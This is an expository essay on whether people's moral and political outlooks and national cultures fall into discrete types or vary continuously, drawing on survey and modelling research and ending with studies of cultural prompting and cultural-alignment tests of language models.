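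Guy Kahane, Jim Everett and colleagues (2018), in *Beyond Sacrificial Harm*, argue that these dilemmas capture only part of utilitarianism, which also requires people to do a great deal to help strangers. Their nine-item Oxford Utilitarianism Scale measures the two parts separately. *Impartial beneficence* is concern for everyone's well-being, near or far, and one item is that a person should give up a leg if that is the only way to save someone else's life. *Instrumental harm* is the willingness to harm some people for the greater good, for example by torturing an innocent person to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds.

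In the general population, impartial beneficence and instrumental harm were largely independent. People who scored higher on impartial beneficence tended to be more empathetic and more religious, while those who scored higher on instrumental harm tended to have less empathy and more psychopathic traits. If a quarter of people score high on each scale and the scales are unrelated, only about 6% will score high on both. Most people who give the "utilitarian" answer to a trolley dilemma are therefore not utilitarians in the fuller sense of scoring high on both, and the label doesn't reliably predict their views on charity.

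In a sample of moral philosophers, however, the two scores were closely associated. One explanation is that philosophers learn utilitarianism as a theory and then accept or reject its parts together. People who already held both views may also have been more likely to take up the subject. In either case, this kind of learned commitment could create a type, much as a demanding religious community might. A strong correlation doesn't show that it has, because philosophers could still vary smoothly in how far they accept the theory.

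### How left and right judge concrete acts

The strongest evidence against treating liberals and conservatives as two moral types comes from asking about particular acts. In February 2022, the polling company YouGov showed 1,598 British and 2,375 American adults short descriptions of two acts at a time and asked which was more wrong. In one pair, one man lied about how many days he had taken off work, and another left his dog out in the rain as a punishment. The pairs came from a set of 74 acts, each violating one of the five foundations. Respondents could also say that two acts were about the same. In April 2023, another 2,321 Americans compared pairs of items from the moral foundations questionnaire in the same way.

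The researchers gave each act a severity score using a version of the Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies reward models. They estimated the scores separately for people on the left and on the right, then measured how closely the two sets agreed.

| Groups compared | Acts, Britain | Acts, United States | Questionnaire items, United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left and right | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.37 |
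| Strongly left and strongly right | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.05 |

These are correlations, so 1 would mean the two groups' scores rise and fall together perfectly. The correlation between 2020 Trump and Biden voters was 0.95 for the acts. The British figure for the extremes is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.26 to 0.89, because only 4.5% of British respondents placed themselves there.

The familiar political differences appeared when people compared the questionnaire's abstract items, but most of them shrank when people judged concrete acts. Conservatives still judged disloyalty somewhat more harshly, and liberals judged cruelty more harshly, but ideology had no clear relationship to judgements about purity. Every ideological group rated violations of care, fairness and purity as worse, on average, than violations of loyalty and authority.

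The correlations of 0.91 and 0.37 differ partly because the acts ranged from trivial to appalling, while the questionnaire items were much closer to each other in importance. A correlation depends on how large the disagreements are relative to this range. Suppose each group's scores depart from a set of shared scores by a standard deviation of 0.3. If the shared scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between the groups is 1 / (1 + 0.09), or 0.92. If the shared scores have a standard deviation of only 0.3, the same disagreements give a correlation of 0.5. This can't be the whole explanation, because for every foundation except loyalty, the absolute differences between left and right were also smaller for the acts.

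Comparing acts in pairs also hides differences in how severely people judge acts overall. A high moralist who finds every act outrageous and a low moralist who finds every act slightly wrong can choose the same act in every pair. The experiments therefore show that left and right rank these acts similarly, but not whether one side condemns more overall.

Moral types could also exist within both political camps. Suppose half of the liberals and half of the conservatives judge mainly by what a person intended, and the rest judge mainly by the harm done. The two camps would have the same average scores, even though each contained two types. Six comparisons per respondent give little information about how any one person judges.

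The acts were also deliberately apolitical, and none mentioned abortion, immigration or particular social groups. This is reasonable in a test of moral intuitions, since people's answers on such issues may simply follow their party's position. But it leaves out many of the cases where people disagree.

In *Liberals and Conservatives See Different Victims*, Womick, Kubin and colleagues find across twelve studies that liberals and conservatives disagree about who is especially vulnerable to harm. These assumptions about vulnerability usually explain the link between ideology and moral judgement better than moral foundations do. They concern four kinds of target: the environment, marginalised groups, the powerful, and the divine. Dolan (2026), in *New psychology research pinpoints a key factor separating liberal and conservative morality*, explains that, on this account, both sides share a morality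 based on preventing harm.

The nurse and her brother could disagree about assisted death for a similar reason. She may think of frail patients who feel pressure to die, while he thinks of patients whom the law forces to go on suffering. Both could have the same high score for care, and an assistant that stored only that score could not predict their disagreement.

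## People who mix types or connect their views differently

The nurse might hold a mixture of outlooks, or she and her brother might connect the same opinions in different ways. Researchers have built models for both cases, which a single label or a short list of scores would not easily capture. According to another theory, whether types or dimensions fit better depends on the issue, because a person's attitude can vary smoothly on one issue and flip between two states on another.

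### Belonging partly to several types

In latent class models and hybrid factor mixture models, everyone belongs wholly to one class, even if the researcher is unsure which. A *mixed membership* model instead gives each person a share in each of K pure types. The shares are never negative and add up to one. The probability that a person gives a particular answer is

P(answer) = g₁ × P(answer | type 1) + … + g_K × P(answer | type K),

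where g₁ to g_K are the person's shares. Suppose that pure members of three types call assisted death wrong with probabilities of 90%, 20% and 50%. Someone with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 then calls it wrong with probability 0.54 + 0.06 + 0.05, or 65%.

The shares are the chances that the person draws on each type when she answers a question, not a researcher's uncertainty about which type she belongs to. Suppose a second question has the same three probabilities of a "wrong" answer, one for each type. In a mixed membership model, she draws on her types afresh for each question, so she answers "wrong" to both 0.65 × 0.65, or 42%, of the time. If 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 were instead the chances that she belonged wholly to each type, she would answer "wrong" to both 52% of the time and would less often give one strict answer and one lenient one.

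*A Mixed-Membership Approach to the Assessment of Political Ideology from Survey Responses* (Gross and Manrique-Vallier, 2012) connects this idea to political scientist John Zaller's theory of how people answer surveys. Zaller argues that people have various considerations in mind and answer from whichever one comes up, so they can answer the same question differently on different days.

They applied the model to 279 Americans who responded to 19 statements about equality, hard work and government in 1983. Two profiles, which they call conservative and liberal for short, accounted for 60.4% and 37.3% of the responses. A third, associated with answering "can't decide", accounted for the rest.

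| Statement (shortened) | Pure conservatives who agree | Pure liberals who agree |
|---|---|---|
| People who work hard almost always get what they want | 64% | 21% |
| Most people who don't get ahead have only themselves to blame | 77% | 19% |
| Unequal chances are one of the country's big problems | 30% | 88% |
| Society should ensure that everyone has an equal opportunity | 82% | 89% |
| Some people are better at running things and should be allowed to | 95% | 85% |

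The most common answer to 14 of the 19 statements is probably the same across the profiles. The profiles differ most on whether hard work pays off and whether Americans already have equal chances, and much less on whether people should have equal chances.

The model also estimates how much each person mixes types. If everyone had a share close to 1 in a single type, it would reduce to a latent class model. Gross and Manrique-Vallier found that most people belonged mainly to one profile, although mixing was still common enough to matter. Their starting assumptions slightly favored this result, and the sample was small. The profiles themselves are also uncertain, because a two-profile model scored better on the one formal index they report. That model merged the liberals and conservatives into a single profile, which produced 97% of the responses.

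Draca and Schwarz (2018), in *How Polarised are Citizens?*, used a much larger dataset of 82,338 observations from 17 countries in Europe and North America between 1989 and 2010. They modelled each person as a mixture of ideologies using latent Dirichlet allocation, a method from text analysis that treats each document as a mixture of topics. With two types, the model separated liberal from conservative views on social issues. With three, it added a type with little confidence in parliament, the civil service, the press and big companies. With four, this distrustful type split in two. The researchers preferred the four-type version because it best matched the combinations of positions held by people outside the estimation sample. They named the types Liberal Centrist, Conservative Centrist, Left Anarchist and Right Anarchist, using "anarchist" to mean opposed to current institutions.

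In the United States, the combined share of the two anarchist types rose from about 30% in the 1989–1993 survey wave to 50% in the 2005–2009 wave. The total would rise if many people drew on those types a little more often, so the increase doesn't mean that half of Americans had become anarchists. Draca and Schwarz estimate that someone with a 50% share in either anarchist type was 38% more likely than average to vote for a populist party, even after they accounted for where people placed themselves between left and right.

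The four types look rather like the corners of a square, with liberal or conservative social views on one axis and trust or distrust of institutions on the other. Two scales would therefore capture much of the result, but not which institutions each type distrusts. The left type distrusts churches and the armed forces, while the right type distrusts the civil service, trade unions and the press.

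A person's shares are continuous coordinates. With two pure types, a share of 0.7 in one is a position on the line between them. With three, the shares mark a point in a triangle, like the weights in archetypal analysis. Mixed membership is thus a kind of dimensional model whose extremes have names, and some AI preference models use prototypes in the same way. Mixed membership adds the assumptions that nobody lies beyond the pure types and that the probability of each answer changes linearly from one type to another.

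### Grouping people by how their opinions go together

Latent class and mixed membership models both describe people by the answers they tend to give. *Relational class analysis*, or RCA, groups people by how their answers go together, so two people who disagree about everything can be in the same group. Consider a devout factory worker who opposes abortion and wants higher taxes on the rich, and a secular lawyer who accepts abortion and wants lower taxes. They are opponents on both issues, but they agree on which positions belong together. The method has four steps:

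1. For each person, compute the difference between the answers to every pair of questions.
2. For each pair of people, compare these differences. The score is high if they match or if one set is the reverse of the other.
3. Treat the people as points in a network, with stronger links between those with higher scores.
4. Divide the network into groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them.

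In *Neither Ideologues nor Agnostics*, Baldassarri and Goldberg (2014) applied RCA to American election surveys from 1984 to 2004. The questions covered economics, civil rights, foreign policy and moral issues such as abortion and gay rights. They found the same three groups throughout the period, except in one year, when they had to merge a fourth group into the others.

| Group | Share of respondents | How their opinions go together |
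|---|---|---|
| Ideologues | 33.7% | Conservative views on one topic go with conservative views on the others |
| Alternatives | 41.0% | Economic and civil rights views go together, but moral views are separate from them or opposed |
| Agnostics | 25.3% | The same links as among ideologues, but much weaker |

If the groups are real, one set of dimensions does not fit everyone in the same way. An ideologue who opposes abortion is probably also economically conservative, but an alternative's opposition to abortion is little help in predicting their economic views. Separate moral and economic scales could still record where each person stands. But a system would make mistakes if it used a single rule, estimated from the whole population, to infer opinions a person had not given.

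Baldassarri and Goldberg trace the groups to social position. Rich churchgoers and poor people who never attend church tend to be ideologues, while rich secular people and poor believers tend to be alternatives. Income doesn't correlate with moral conservatism in the population as a whole, but high earners are more morally conservative among ideologues and less so among alternatives. They argue that people whose class and religion pull them in opposite directions come to organise their political views differently.

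### Does RCA find true groups?

Boutyline (2017), in *Improving the Measurement of Shared Cultural Schemas with Correlational Class Analysis*, tested RCA on the example that Amir Goldberg, its inventor, had used to introduce it. Four people rate seven kinds of music from 1 to 5:

- A: 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 3, 3
- B: 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 1, 1
- C: 3, 3, 3, 1, 1, 5, 5
- D: 1, 5, 1, 4, 4, 4, 2

B's ratings are A's minus 2, and C's are 11 minus twice A's, so all three follow the same pattern, shifted, stretched or flipped. D follows a different pattern. RCA's score for A and C is only about 0.3 out of 1, barely above the 0.2 for A and D. When Boutyline made 200 copies of each person, RCA put C in a separate group.

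Boutyline's alternative, correlational class analysis (CCA), replaces the score with the ordinary correlation between two people's answers, ignoring its sign. The result is 1 for every pair among A, B and C, and 0.25 between D and each of the others. In 5,000 simulated datasets with known groups, median accuracy was 0.87 for CCA and 0.74 for RCA, on a scale where 0 means no relation to the true groups and 1 means a perfect match. RCA also assumes that about as many people follow a pattern as follow its reverse. In a second set of simulations without this assumption, RCA's accuracy fell to 0.67, while CCA's stayed at 0.87.

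RCA thus recovers groups imperfectly when they exist, and the results depend on the choice of method. On a 1993 survey of American musical tastes, RCA found three groups and the correlational method found four, only two of which matched RCA's. Sotoudeh and DiMaggio (2023), in *Coping With Plenitude*, compared both methods with eight variants and concluded that none is best for all data. *Ideal-Type Class Analysis*, a conference paper from August 2026, proposes scoring how closely each person resembles a few predefined patterns instead of assigning everyone to a group, which reintroduces continuous coordinates.

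Boutyline's simulated populations were all built from a set of distinct patterns, so they can't show what happens when everyone's views vary along the same dimensions. Suppose moral and economic conservatism are unrelated in the population and both normally distributed. We could put people who are above average on both or below average on both into one group, and everyone else into another, which is a crude version of what RCA does. Moral and economic conservatism would then correlate at about +0.64 in the first group and −0.64 in the second. People near the middle of both scales would show no clear pattern and could be mistaken for agnostics.

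The social differences would follow too. If high earners tend to be economically conservative, income will correlate with moral conservatism positively in the first group, negatively in the second, and not at all in the whole population. If believers also tend to be morally conservative, rich believers and poor non-believers will be more common in the first group. Baldassarri and Goldberg found these patterns, so their evidence on income and religion doesn't show whether alternatives organise politics differently or are just people in two corners of a shared space.

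It is fairer to define the groups without looking at their opinions. Boutyline (2017), in *Theories and Methods for a Cognitive Macro-Sociology of Culture*, reports a study with Stephen Vaisey that compared 44 demographic groups in the American election survey of 2000. The groups differed in how tightly their members' opinions were connected, but not in which opinions went together. This result is consistent with the existence of ideologues and agnostics, but not of alternatives. Boutyline and Vaisey also searched for groups in the opinions themselves and reached the same conclusion, which counts against the objection that each demographic group contains both ideologues and alternatives whose opposite patterns cancel out. The case for a large group of Americans who connect their political opinions in a different way is therefore weak.

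The evidence on moral values is thinner. *Exploring inclusiveness towards immigrants as related to basic values* describes a study that compared liberals and conservatives by drawing their moral values as networks, with links between values that go together. Among liberals, care and fairness formed one cluster, and loyalty, authority and purity another, with comparatively weak links between the two. The clusters were less separate among conservatives. If this is right, loyalty scores predict concern for care better among conservatives than among liberals. However, if nearly all the liberals in a sample score high on care, the narrow range will make care look weakly linked to other values, even if liberals organise their values as everyone else does.

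### Attitudes that switch

Han van der Maas, a psychologist at the University of Amsterdam, and his colleagues treat one person's attitude to an issue as a network of separate beliefs and feelings. Each is either favourable or unfavourable, and connected ones push each other to match. They take the mathematics from the Ising model, which physicists use to explain how the atoms in a magnet line up. Van der Maas says these networks behave continuously or discretely depending on how involved the person is in the issue.

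A simple version shows why. Let m be the overall attitude, from −1 (fully against) to +1 (fully in favour), and let h be the balance of information the person has received. If every element influences every other equally, the attitude settles where

m = tanh(A × m + h).

The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and +1. A is the strength of the pull between elements, and it grows with involvement. If A is below 1, each value of h gives exactly one attitude, but if A is above 1, two stable attitudes are possible when the information is fairly balanced. The table compares A = 0.5 with A = 2.

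| Information (h) | Low involvement | High involvement, starting in favour | High involvement, starting against |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | −0.75 | −0.99 | −0.99 |
| −0.3 | −0.50 | +0.91 | −0.98 |
| 0 | 0.00 | +0.96 | −0.96 |
| +0.3 | +0.50 | +0.98 | −0.91 |
| +0.6 | +0.75 | +0.99 | +0.99 |

The uninvolved person's attitude follows the information. A highly involved person in favour hardly moves until the information reaches about −0.53, then switches to almost complete opposition, and switches back only when the information rises to +0.53. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*, and mathematicians call the whole arrangement a *cusp*.

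Van der Maas, Dalege and Waldorp (2020), in *The polarization within and across individuals*, connected many such people in a social network and called the result the hierarchical Ising opinion model. The model reproduces people's resistance to persuasion and the finding that merely thinking about an issue can make an attitude more extreme. In the simulations, a population can also polarise. These results show that the mechanism could produce these effects, but other mechanisms could too.

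The theory is hard to test because researchers have to measure both information and involvement. *Discrete Model of Opinion Changes Using Knowledge and Emotions as Control Variables* lists several candidates for each. Researchers have used pressure to conform in place of information, and an issue's importance or a person's preconceptions in place of involvement. *Quantitative Agent Based Model of Opinion Dynamics* calls applying the cusp to real life "extremely cumbersome" for this reason. Having so many variables to choose from also makes it easy to explain away a failed prediction.

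The broadest test so far gave mixed results. In *Involvement as a Polarizing Factor?*, Hoffstadt, Smal and colleagues (2025) analysed five large surveys from 79 countries. Involved people tended to have more extreme attitudes, and the data on COVID-19 vaccines matched the model's predictions. For general political orientation and attitudes towards the European Union, involvement either had no effect or was associated with patterns that contradicted the model. Van der Maas was one of the researchers, so the failures can't be the result of a critic choosing an unfair test. He and his colleagues might reply that the model concerns specific issues, whereas a left-right position sums up many of them. That is plausible, but the vaccine data would still be the main support for the model from these surveys.

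Comparing involved and uninvolved people at one moment can't reveal sudden switches or hysteresis. It also can't show whether involvement makes attitudes extreme or extreme attitudes lead people to get involved. Researchers would have to follow the same people as the arguments around them changed, and check whether the involved ones switched late and all at once.

If the theory holds for some issues, a survey of the general public could find a continuum where a survey of activists found two groups. *Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* makes the wider point that similar networks can produce either continuous latent variables or categories. Finding two groups on one issue would not mean that there are two types of moral outlook. If people split into two groups on each of ten unrelated issues, there would be 1,024 possible combinations, and a few types would emerge only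 if the issues were linked.

The siblings' assistant would then need to record how much each issue matters to the person, as well as a score for each opinion. The nurse cares for dying patients, while her brother may seldom think about assisted death. A new argument might shift his view a little, while hers might not change at all or might reverse.

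## Countries and cultures as types

A developer often knows which country a user lives in before knowing anything about the user's opinions, so country is the easiest label to get. The nurse and her brother live in the same country, so an assistant can't use this label to tell them apart. It could still use the label to distinguish both of them from siblings in Cairo or Seoul, if moral outlooks differ enough between countries. Many researchers assume they do, and write about individualist and collectivist cultures, or Protestant and Confucian ones, as though each were a type.

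### How a cultural typology is made

Most typologies of cultures come from the same three steps:

1. Researchers ask people in many countries the same questions and average the answers within each country.
2. They look for averages that rise and fall together across countries, and reduce them to a few dimensions.
3. They divide the countries into groups, either with a cutoff on one dimension or with borders around countries that lie close together.

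The best-known result is the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which places 53 societies on two dimensions using the World Values Survey (Inglehart and Welzel 2010, *Changing Mass Priorities*). The first dimension runs from traditional to secular-rational values. Societies at the traditional end stress religion, national pride and obedience, and reject divorce, abortion and euthanasia. The second runs from survival values, such as economic security and conformity, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and political participation. In a factor analysis of ten indicators, the two dimensions explain more than 70% of the variation between countries. Countries also keep their relative positions, with correlations of 0.92 and 0.95 between successive rounds of the survey.

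The borders on the map enclose groups such as Protestant Europe, the Orthodox countries and the English-speaking world. They follow religion, language and history, not just gaps in the data, so they are partly an interpretation. They aren't arbitrary, though. Inglehart and Welzel point out that Schwartz found very similar groups among 76 countries using different questions and kinds of sample. But countries with a shared history would also end up near each other if cultures varied smoothly instead of forming distinct types.

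Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, built the other famous scheme from surveys of IBM employees around 1970. He scored each country on four dimensions, including individualism. Other researchers often turn his scores into types. For example, *Values, Norms, and Peer Effects on Weight Status*, a study of 21 countries, classifies a country as "individualistic" if it scores above 60. Finland, with 63, is therefore individualistic, while Poland, with 60, is collectivistic, as is Portugal, with 27.

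The scores are also in dispute. Minkov (2017) argues in *A revision of Hofstede's model of national culture* that the model "rests partly on faith" because nobody has fully replicated it. In 2023 The Culture Factor, the consultancy associated with Hofstede's framework, replaced its individualism scores after complaints about old and unrepresentative data. Such a revision can move a country near the cutoff from one type to another even if its people haven't changed.

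Both schemes are continuous at the level of countries. Inferring a person's outlook from their country's position is a second and larger leap, because a dimension that describes countries need not describe people. Suppose one person in a country scores 2 on loyalty and 4 on care, and another scores 4 on loyalty and 2 on care. In a second country, one person scores 5 on loyalty and 7 on care, and another scores 7 on loyalty and 5 on care. Both averages are 3 in the first country and 6 in the second, so loyalty and care rise together across countries, but within each country the person who scores higher on loyalty scores lower on care.

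Similarly, Hofstede found no dimensions among individuals that matched his four dimensions for countries, as Fischer, Vauclair and colleagues note in *Are individual-level and country-level value structures different?*. Inglehart and Welzel accept that a relationship at one level may not hold at the other, but reply that this doesn't make national averages illegitimate. Economists average incomes in the same way. This is a good defence of the map as a description of societies, but a developer who uses it to guess one user's views is reasoning from a national average back to an individual.

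### How much a country explains

Inglehart and Welzel also write that differences between countries "dwarf the differences within given societies". The share of people who say that God is very important in their lives ranges from 3% in the most secular countries to 98% in the most traditional. Nationality also predicts a person's position on the map better than education, occupation, income, sex or region. University-educated Americans are 2.5 times as far from university-educated Germans as they are from other Americans.

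Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, came to nearly the opposite conclusion from three datasets:

- 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, who completed an older questionnaire by Schwartz
- 42,359 people in representative samples from 19 European countries, who rated Schwartz's portraits
- 84,887 people in representative samples from 62 countries, who took the World Values Survey

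*Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* (Hanel, Maio and colleagues, 2018) reports more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most. On average, country explained only 2–12% of individual differences in values. But it explained about 25% of the variation in how much people valued being devout, and conformity values alone looked like good candidates for culture in the sense of something compatriots share.

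Fischer and Schwartz tested and ruled out two other possible explanations for their findings. The first is that people judge themselves against their neighbours, which would hide differences between countries. For example, a moderately religious woman in a very devout country might rate herself as not very religious. The second is that people in different countries have different habits of using the rating scale.

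The table converts gaps between two countries into differences between people. It assumes that scores in both countries are normally distributed with the same spread, and it weights the countries equally.

| Gap between averages, in within-country standard deviations | Overlap of the two distributions | Chance that a random person from the higher country outscores one from the lower | Share of variance due to country |
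|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 6% |
| 1 | 62% | 76% | 20% |
| 2 | 32% | 92% | 50% |

When two countries' average scores differ by half a standard deviation, a randomly chosen person from the higher-scoring country will score lower than a randomly chosen person from the other country more than a third of the time.

Part of the disagreement comes from comparing only group averages. Suppose that two countries differ by 0.5 standard deviations, and that graduates in each differ from non-graduates by 0.2. The gap between the countries is then 2.5 times the gap between graduates and non-graduates, as in the comparison of Americans and Germans, but the two populations still overlap by 80%. Nationality can be a better predictor than education even when neither predicts much, because most of the variation is between people with the same nationality and education.

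Inglehart and Welzel's second argument does take individuals into account. They draw an oval on the map to show the average standard deviation within countries, and it covers a tiny part of the area. This makes countries look more separate than they are, because most of a country's people would fall outside such an oval. Even if it extended a full standard deviation from its centre in every direction, it would contain only 39% of them, assuming the two dimensions were unrelated and normally distributed. Still, Inglehart and Welzel report that most nationalities are at least one or two standard deviations from the Italians, who are in the middle of the map. By the table, country would then account for 20–50% of the variance, far more than Fischer and Schwartz found for most values.

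The choice of topic explains much of this gap. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Krys, 2025) calculated the share due to country for 243 questions in the latest round of the World Values Survey (87,882 respondents in 59 countries). The first five rows below show its averages for single questions on each topic. The last row comes from *Personality traits across countries*, which covers 30 narrow traits.

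| Topic | Average share of variance due to country |
|---|---|
| Sexuality | 31% |
| Religion | 26% |
| Corruption, and migration | 17% each |
| The economy | 13% |
| Science and technology | 9% |
| Personality | 1.8% |

Country explained more than 5% of the variation in only one of the 30 personality traits, "liberalism", which is also the trait closest to a moral outlook. Saucier and colleagues (2014) found a similar pattern in an online survey of people, mostly students, in 30 countries. Countries differed most on religion, family roles and ethnic nationalism, and moderately on moral foundations. The cultural map relies heavily on religion, abortion and homosexuality, so it covers the topics on which countries differ most.

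Combining questions further increases the share of variance that country explains. Suppose country explains 25% of the variance in each of five questions, the five country averages rise and fall together perfectly, and any two of the questions correlate at only 0.2 within countries. When researchers average the five, much of the variation within countries cancels out but the variation between them remains, so country now explains 48%. Inglehart and Welzel chose questions that go together across countries, so their averages show this effect. Their figures and those of Fischer and Schwartz can therefore both be right. But "dwarf" is too strong, because in the analysis by Palikot and colleagues, country never explained more than half of the variance, even for the topics that varied most.

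### Whether a culture needs consensus

If people in the same country disagree so much, it isn't clear what a national culture is. In a 2014 article, Schwartz treats culture as something outside individuals rather than an opinion they share. Researchers can only infer it from its effects, such as the pressure that a country's schools, laws and customs put on everyone. A speed limit similarly slows traffic on average, although some drivers still go faster than others. Individual differences largely cancel out in a national average, and what is left reflects the common pressure.

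This account is coherent, and under it a difference of half a standard deviation is worth studying. But it requires giving up the claim that members of a culture are alike, which was one of De Boeck and his co-authors' two criteria for a type. A culture in Schwartz's sense can be real even if we can infer little about the nurse from it.

Patricia Greenfield, a psychologist at the University of California, Los Angeles, draws a different lesson from the same numbers. In *Sociodemographic Differences Within Countries Produce Variable Cultural Values* (Greenfield, 2013), she argues that people share values with others who live in similar conditions, not with everyone in their country. City dwellers with money and schooling should resemble each other across borders, and so should poor villagers. She also expects that countries have become more alike, and the people within them more varied, as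 trade, cities and schooling have spread.

The available evidence counts against the first part of her argument. Inglehart and Welzel found that highly educated Americans are closer on the cultural map to less educated Americans than to highly educated Europeans. If education shaped values in the same way everywhere, graduates from different countries should be close together. Greenfield could reply that education is only one of the conditions she lists. Evidence also counts against her prediction about countries, for at least some values. In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev reported that countries around the world had grown further apart on values of tolerance and self-expression, especially rich Western countries from the rest, although neighbouring countries had become more alike.

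Hofstede and his colleague Michael Minkov defended treating countries as cultural units in *Is National Culture a Meaningful Concept?* (Minkov and Hofstede, 2012). They used an algorithm to group 299 regions in 28 countries by their average survey answers. If national culture were an illusion, regions of different countries should mix. Even in sub-Saharan Africa, where colonial powers drew borders with little regard for language or culture, 58 of the 64 regions were grouped with other regions of their own country.

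Van Pinxteren (2019), in *National Culture and Africa Revisited*, objects that regions are the wrong units. If two ethnic groups are spread evenly over a country's regions, every region will have the same average however much the groups differ. He repeated the analysis with ethnic and language groups from another survey. Among 26 sub-Saharan countries, 126 of 187 groups (67%) clustered with their compatriots. All nine of Botswana's groups clustered together, but no more than three of Uganda's fourteen did. The 67% figure may overstate cultural similarity within countries, because many of the survey's questions concerned democracy and government. People who live under the same government could answer those alike for reasons that have little to do with culture.

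Neither test can show that compatriots resemble one another, because both begin by averaging. Suppose again that two countries differ by half a standard deviation, and that each has ten regions with 100 respondents each. If regions within a country don't really differ, their averages will still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 0.1. The gap between the countries is five times as large, so an algorithm would sort the regions by nation almost without error, even though the two populations overlap by 80%. Minkov and Hofstede's result is good evidence that borders matter for averages, but it is compatible with nobody being able to reliably guess a stranger's country from her values.

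Averages can also hide divisions within a country, as Magun and his co-authors argued in defence of their value classes. *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences* (2020) calls the average citizen a "fictitious middle or mean person" and proposes comparing distributions instead. The method starts with ten ideal rankings, one for each of Schwartz's values. In the ranking for stimulation, for example, stimulation comes first, its neighbours hedonism and self-direction come next, and tradition, conformity and security come last. The method assigns each respondent to the ideal ranking that correlates best with their own, or leaves them unclassified if no correlation reaches 0.50. Countries are similar if the types fall in the same order from most to least common.

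Sorting people into types keeps information that an average loses. But the ten types are evenly spaced points on Schwartz's circle, so a person halfway between hedonism and stimulation has to be assigned to one or the other. Researchers who only want to know whether a country is divided could report the spread of scores instead.

### Cultures that don't fit a binary

The contrast between individualist and collectivist cultures comes in large part from comparisons of North America with East Asia. In 1991 the psychologists Hazel Markus and Shinobu Kitayama argued that Westerners tend to see themselves as independent, while East Asians tend to see themselves as interdependent, or defined by their relationships. Many researchers then extended this into a contrast between the West and the rest of the world.

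Vivian Vignoles and an international team tested Markus and Kitayama's contrast between independence and interdependence in *Beyond the "East–West" Dichotomy* (2016). They developed a questionnaire with 2,924 students in 16 countries, then gave it to 7,279 adults from 55 cultural groups in 33 countries. They found that independence has seven parts, which include being different from others, relying on oneself, and putting one's own interests before commitments to others. A culture that stresses one of these need not stress the rest. Some of Markus and Kitayama's predictions held, but no single contrast captured the variation. Groups combined independence and interdependence in different ways, depending on their wealth, religious heritage and level of individualism.

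Latin America is the clearest exception to the division of cultures into individualist and collectivist. Kuba Krys and colleagues argued in 2022 that its societies hold collectivist values but encourage people to see themselves as independent. Seven scales can easily record this combination, which fits neither of the two categories.

As a second alternative to the binary, Angela Leung and Dov Cohen (2011) use three types, distinguishing cultures of dignity, face and honour by where a person's worth comes from. In a dignity culture, everyone has equal worth from birth and others can't take it away. In a face culture, worth depends on how others see one's conduct and place in a hierarchy. In an honour culture, people have to claim their worth and defend it against insults, with violence if necessary.

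These sound like differences in kind, and Leung and Cohen's experiments give this some support. They measured how far participants accepted ideas such as violence in defence of honour, and then how helpful and honest the participants were. The sort of person who behaved with the most integrity in one culture behaved with the least in another, so the same attitude to honour went with different conduct depending on the culture. A model that puts all cultures on one scale and varies only their averages can't reproduce this. The result is perhaps the best evidence in this literature that people may connect their views in different ways, but it is thin because it comes from two experiments.

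It doesn't follow that each country is one of the three types. Individuals who reject the ideals around them are central to Leung and Cohen's own theory. Peter Smith and colleagues (2021) asked students in 24 countries how well each of the three outlooks described people where they lived. The answers about face were more useful for distinguishing samples, and those about dignity for distinguishing individuals within a sample. Labeling countries by type may therefore work fairly well for one of the three outlooks and badly for another.

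Countries can also share a value but connect it to different acts. Hanel and colleagues cite research in which Turkish respondents cared about equality as much as other Europeans did but were less supportive of equality between men and women. In most of the other countries, people who valued equality more also supported gender equality more, but in Turkey the link was slightly negative. Hanel's team then asked 630 people, mainly students, in Brazil, India and Britain to describe situations in which particular values mattered. The behaviours they described differed between the countries in several ways and varied a great deal within each. In a second study, participants could usually tell which value an example from another country illustrated. People in different countries seem to agree more on what a value means than on what follows from it, so an AI system could correctly estimate how much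 someone values equality and still wrongly predict their view of a concrete case.

### Country labels in AI systems

AI researchers adopted the cultural map as a ready-made test. Yan Tao, Olga Viberg and two colleagues put the map's ten questions to five OpenAI models in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) and worked out where each model would lie if it were a country. All five were close to the English-speaking countries and Protestant Europe. The researchers then tried *cultural prompting*, in which the user instructs the model to answer as an average person who was born and lives in a given country. They measured success by the distance on the map between the model and the country's real population:

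distance = √((x_model − x_country)² + (y_model − y_country)²),

where x and y are positions on the two dimensions. With the three newer models, cultural prompting reduced the distance for 71–81% of countries and territories.

These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are mostly of historical interest, but the method has limits that better models would not remove. Each coordinate combines several answers, and errors in those answers can cancel. For example, national pride and opposition to abortion both count towards the traditional end, so a model that overstated a country's pride and understated its opposition to abortion could still give the correct coordinate.

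The prompt also asks for an average person, but on some questions no answer is typical. Americans split almost evenly between calling doctor-assisted death wrong, acceptable and not a moral issue, so any single answer would misrepresent about two thirds of them. If a model always gave each country's average answer, it would turn countries into perfect types, with country explaining all of the variation in its responses. Among real people, country explains 2–12% of the variation for most values. Developers who want to simulate a population would do better to compare the model's whole distribution of answers with the survey's, as distributional pluralism requires.

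Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell question whether such tests measure a stable property at all. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), they examine three assumptions:

- *Stability*: a model's cultural position doesn't depend on how the researchers ask.
- *Extrapolability*: a model that matches a culture on some issues will match it on others.
- *Steerability*: a prompt can reliably make a model take a particular culture's perspective.

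All three held up poorly in experiments with leading models of the time. Results changed with the format of the questions, agreement on the tested dimensions poorly predicted agreement on the held-out ones, and prompts shifted the models' answers erratically. Small choices in test design could therefore change a test's conclusion.

The models may have failed to extrapolate because they had learned each country's views unevenly, which more training could improve. Another possible reason is that countries themselves aren't coherent enough for a match on one set of issues to predict a match on another, as the Turkish results on equality suggest. Researchers could separate these explanations by using survey data from people to test how well a country's position on some questions predicts its position on others. They would treat that result as the most a model could be expected to achieve.

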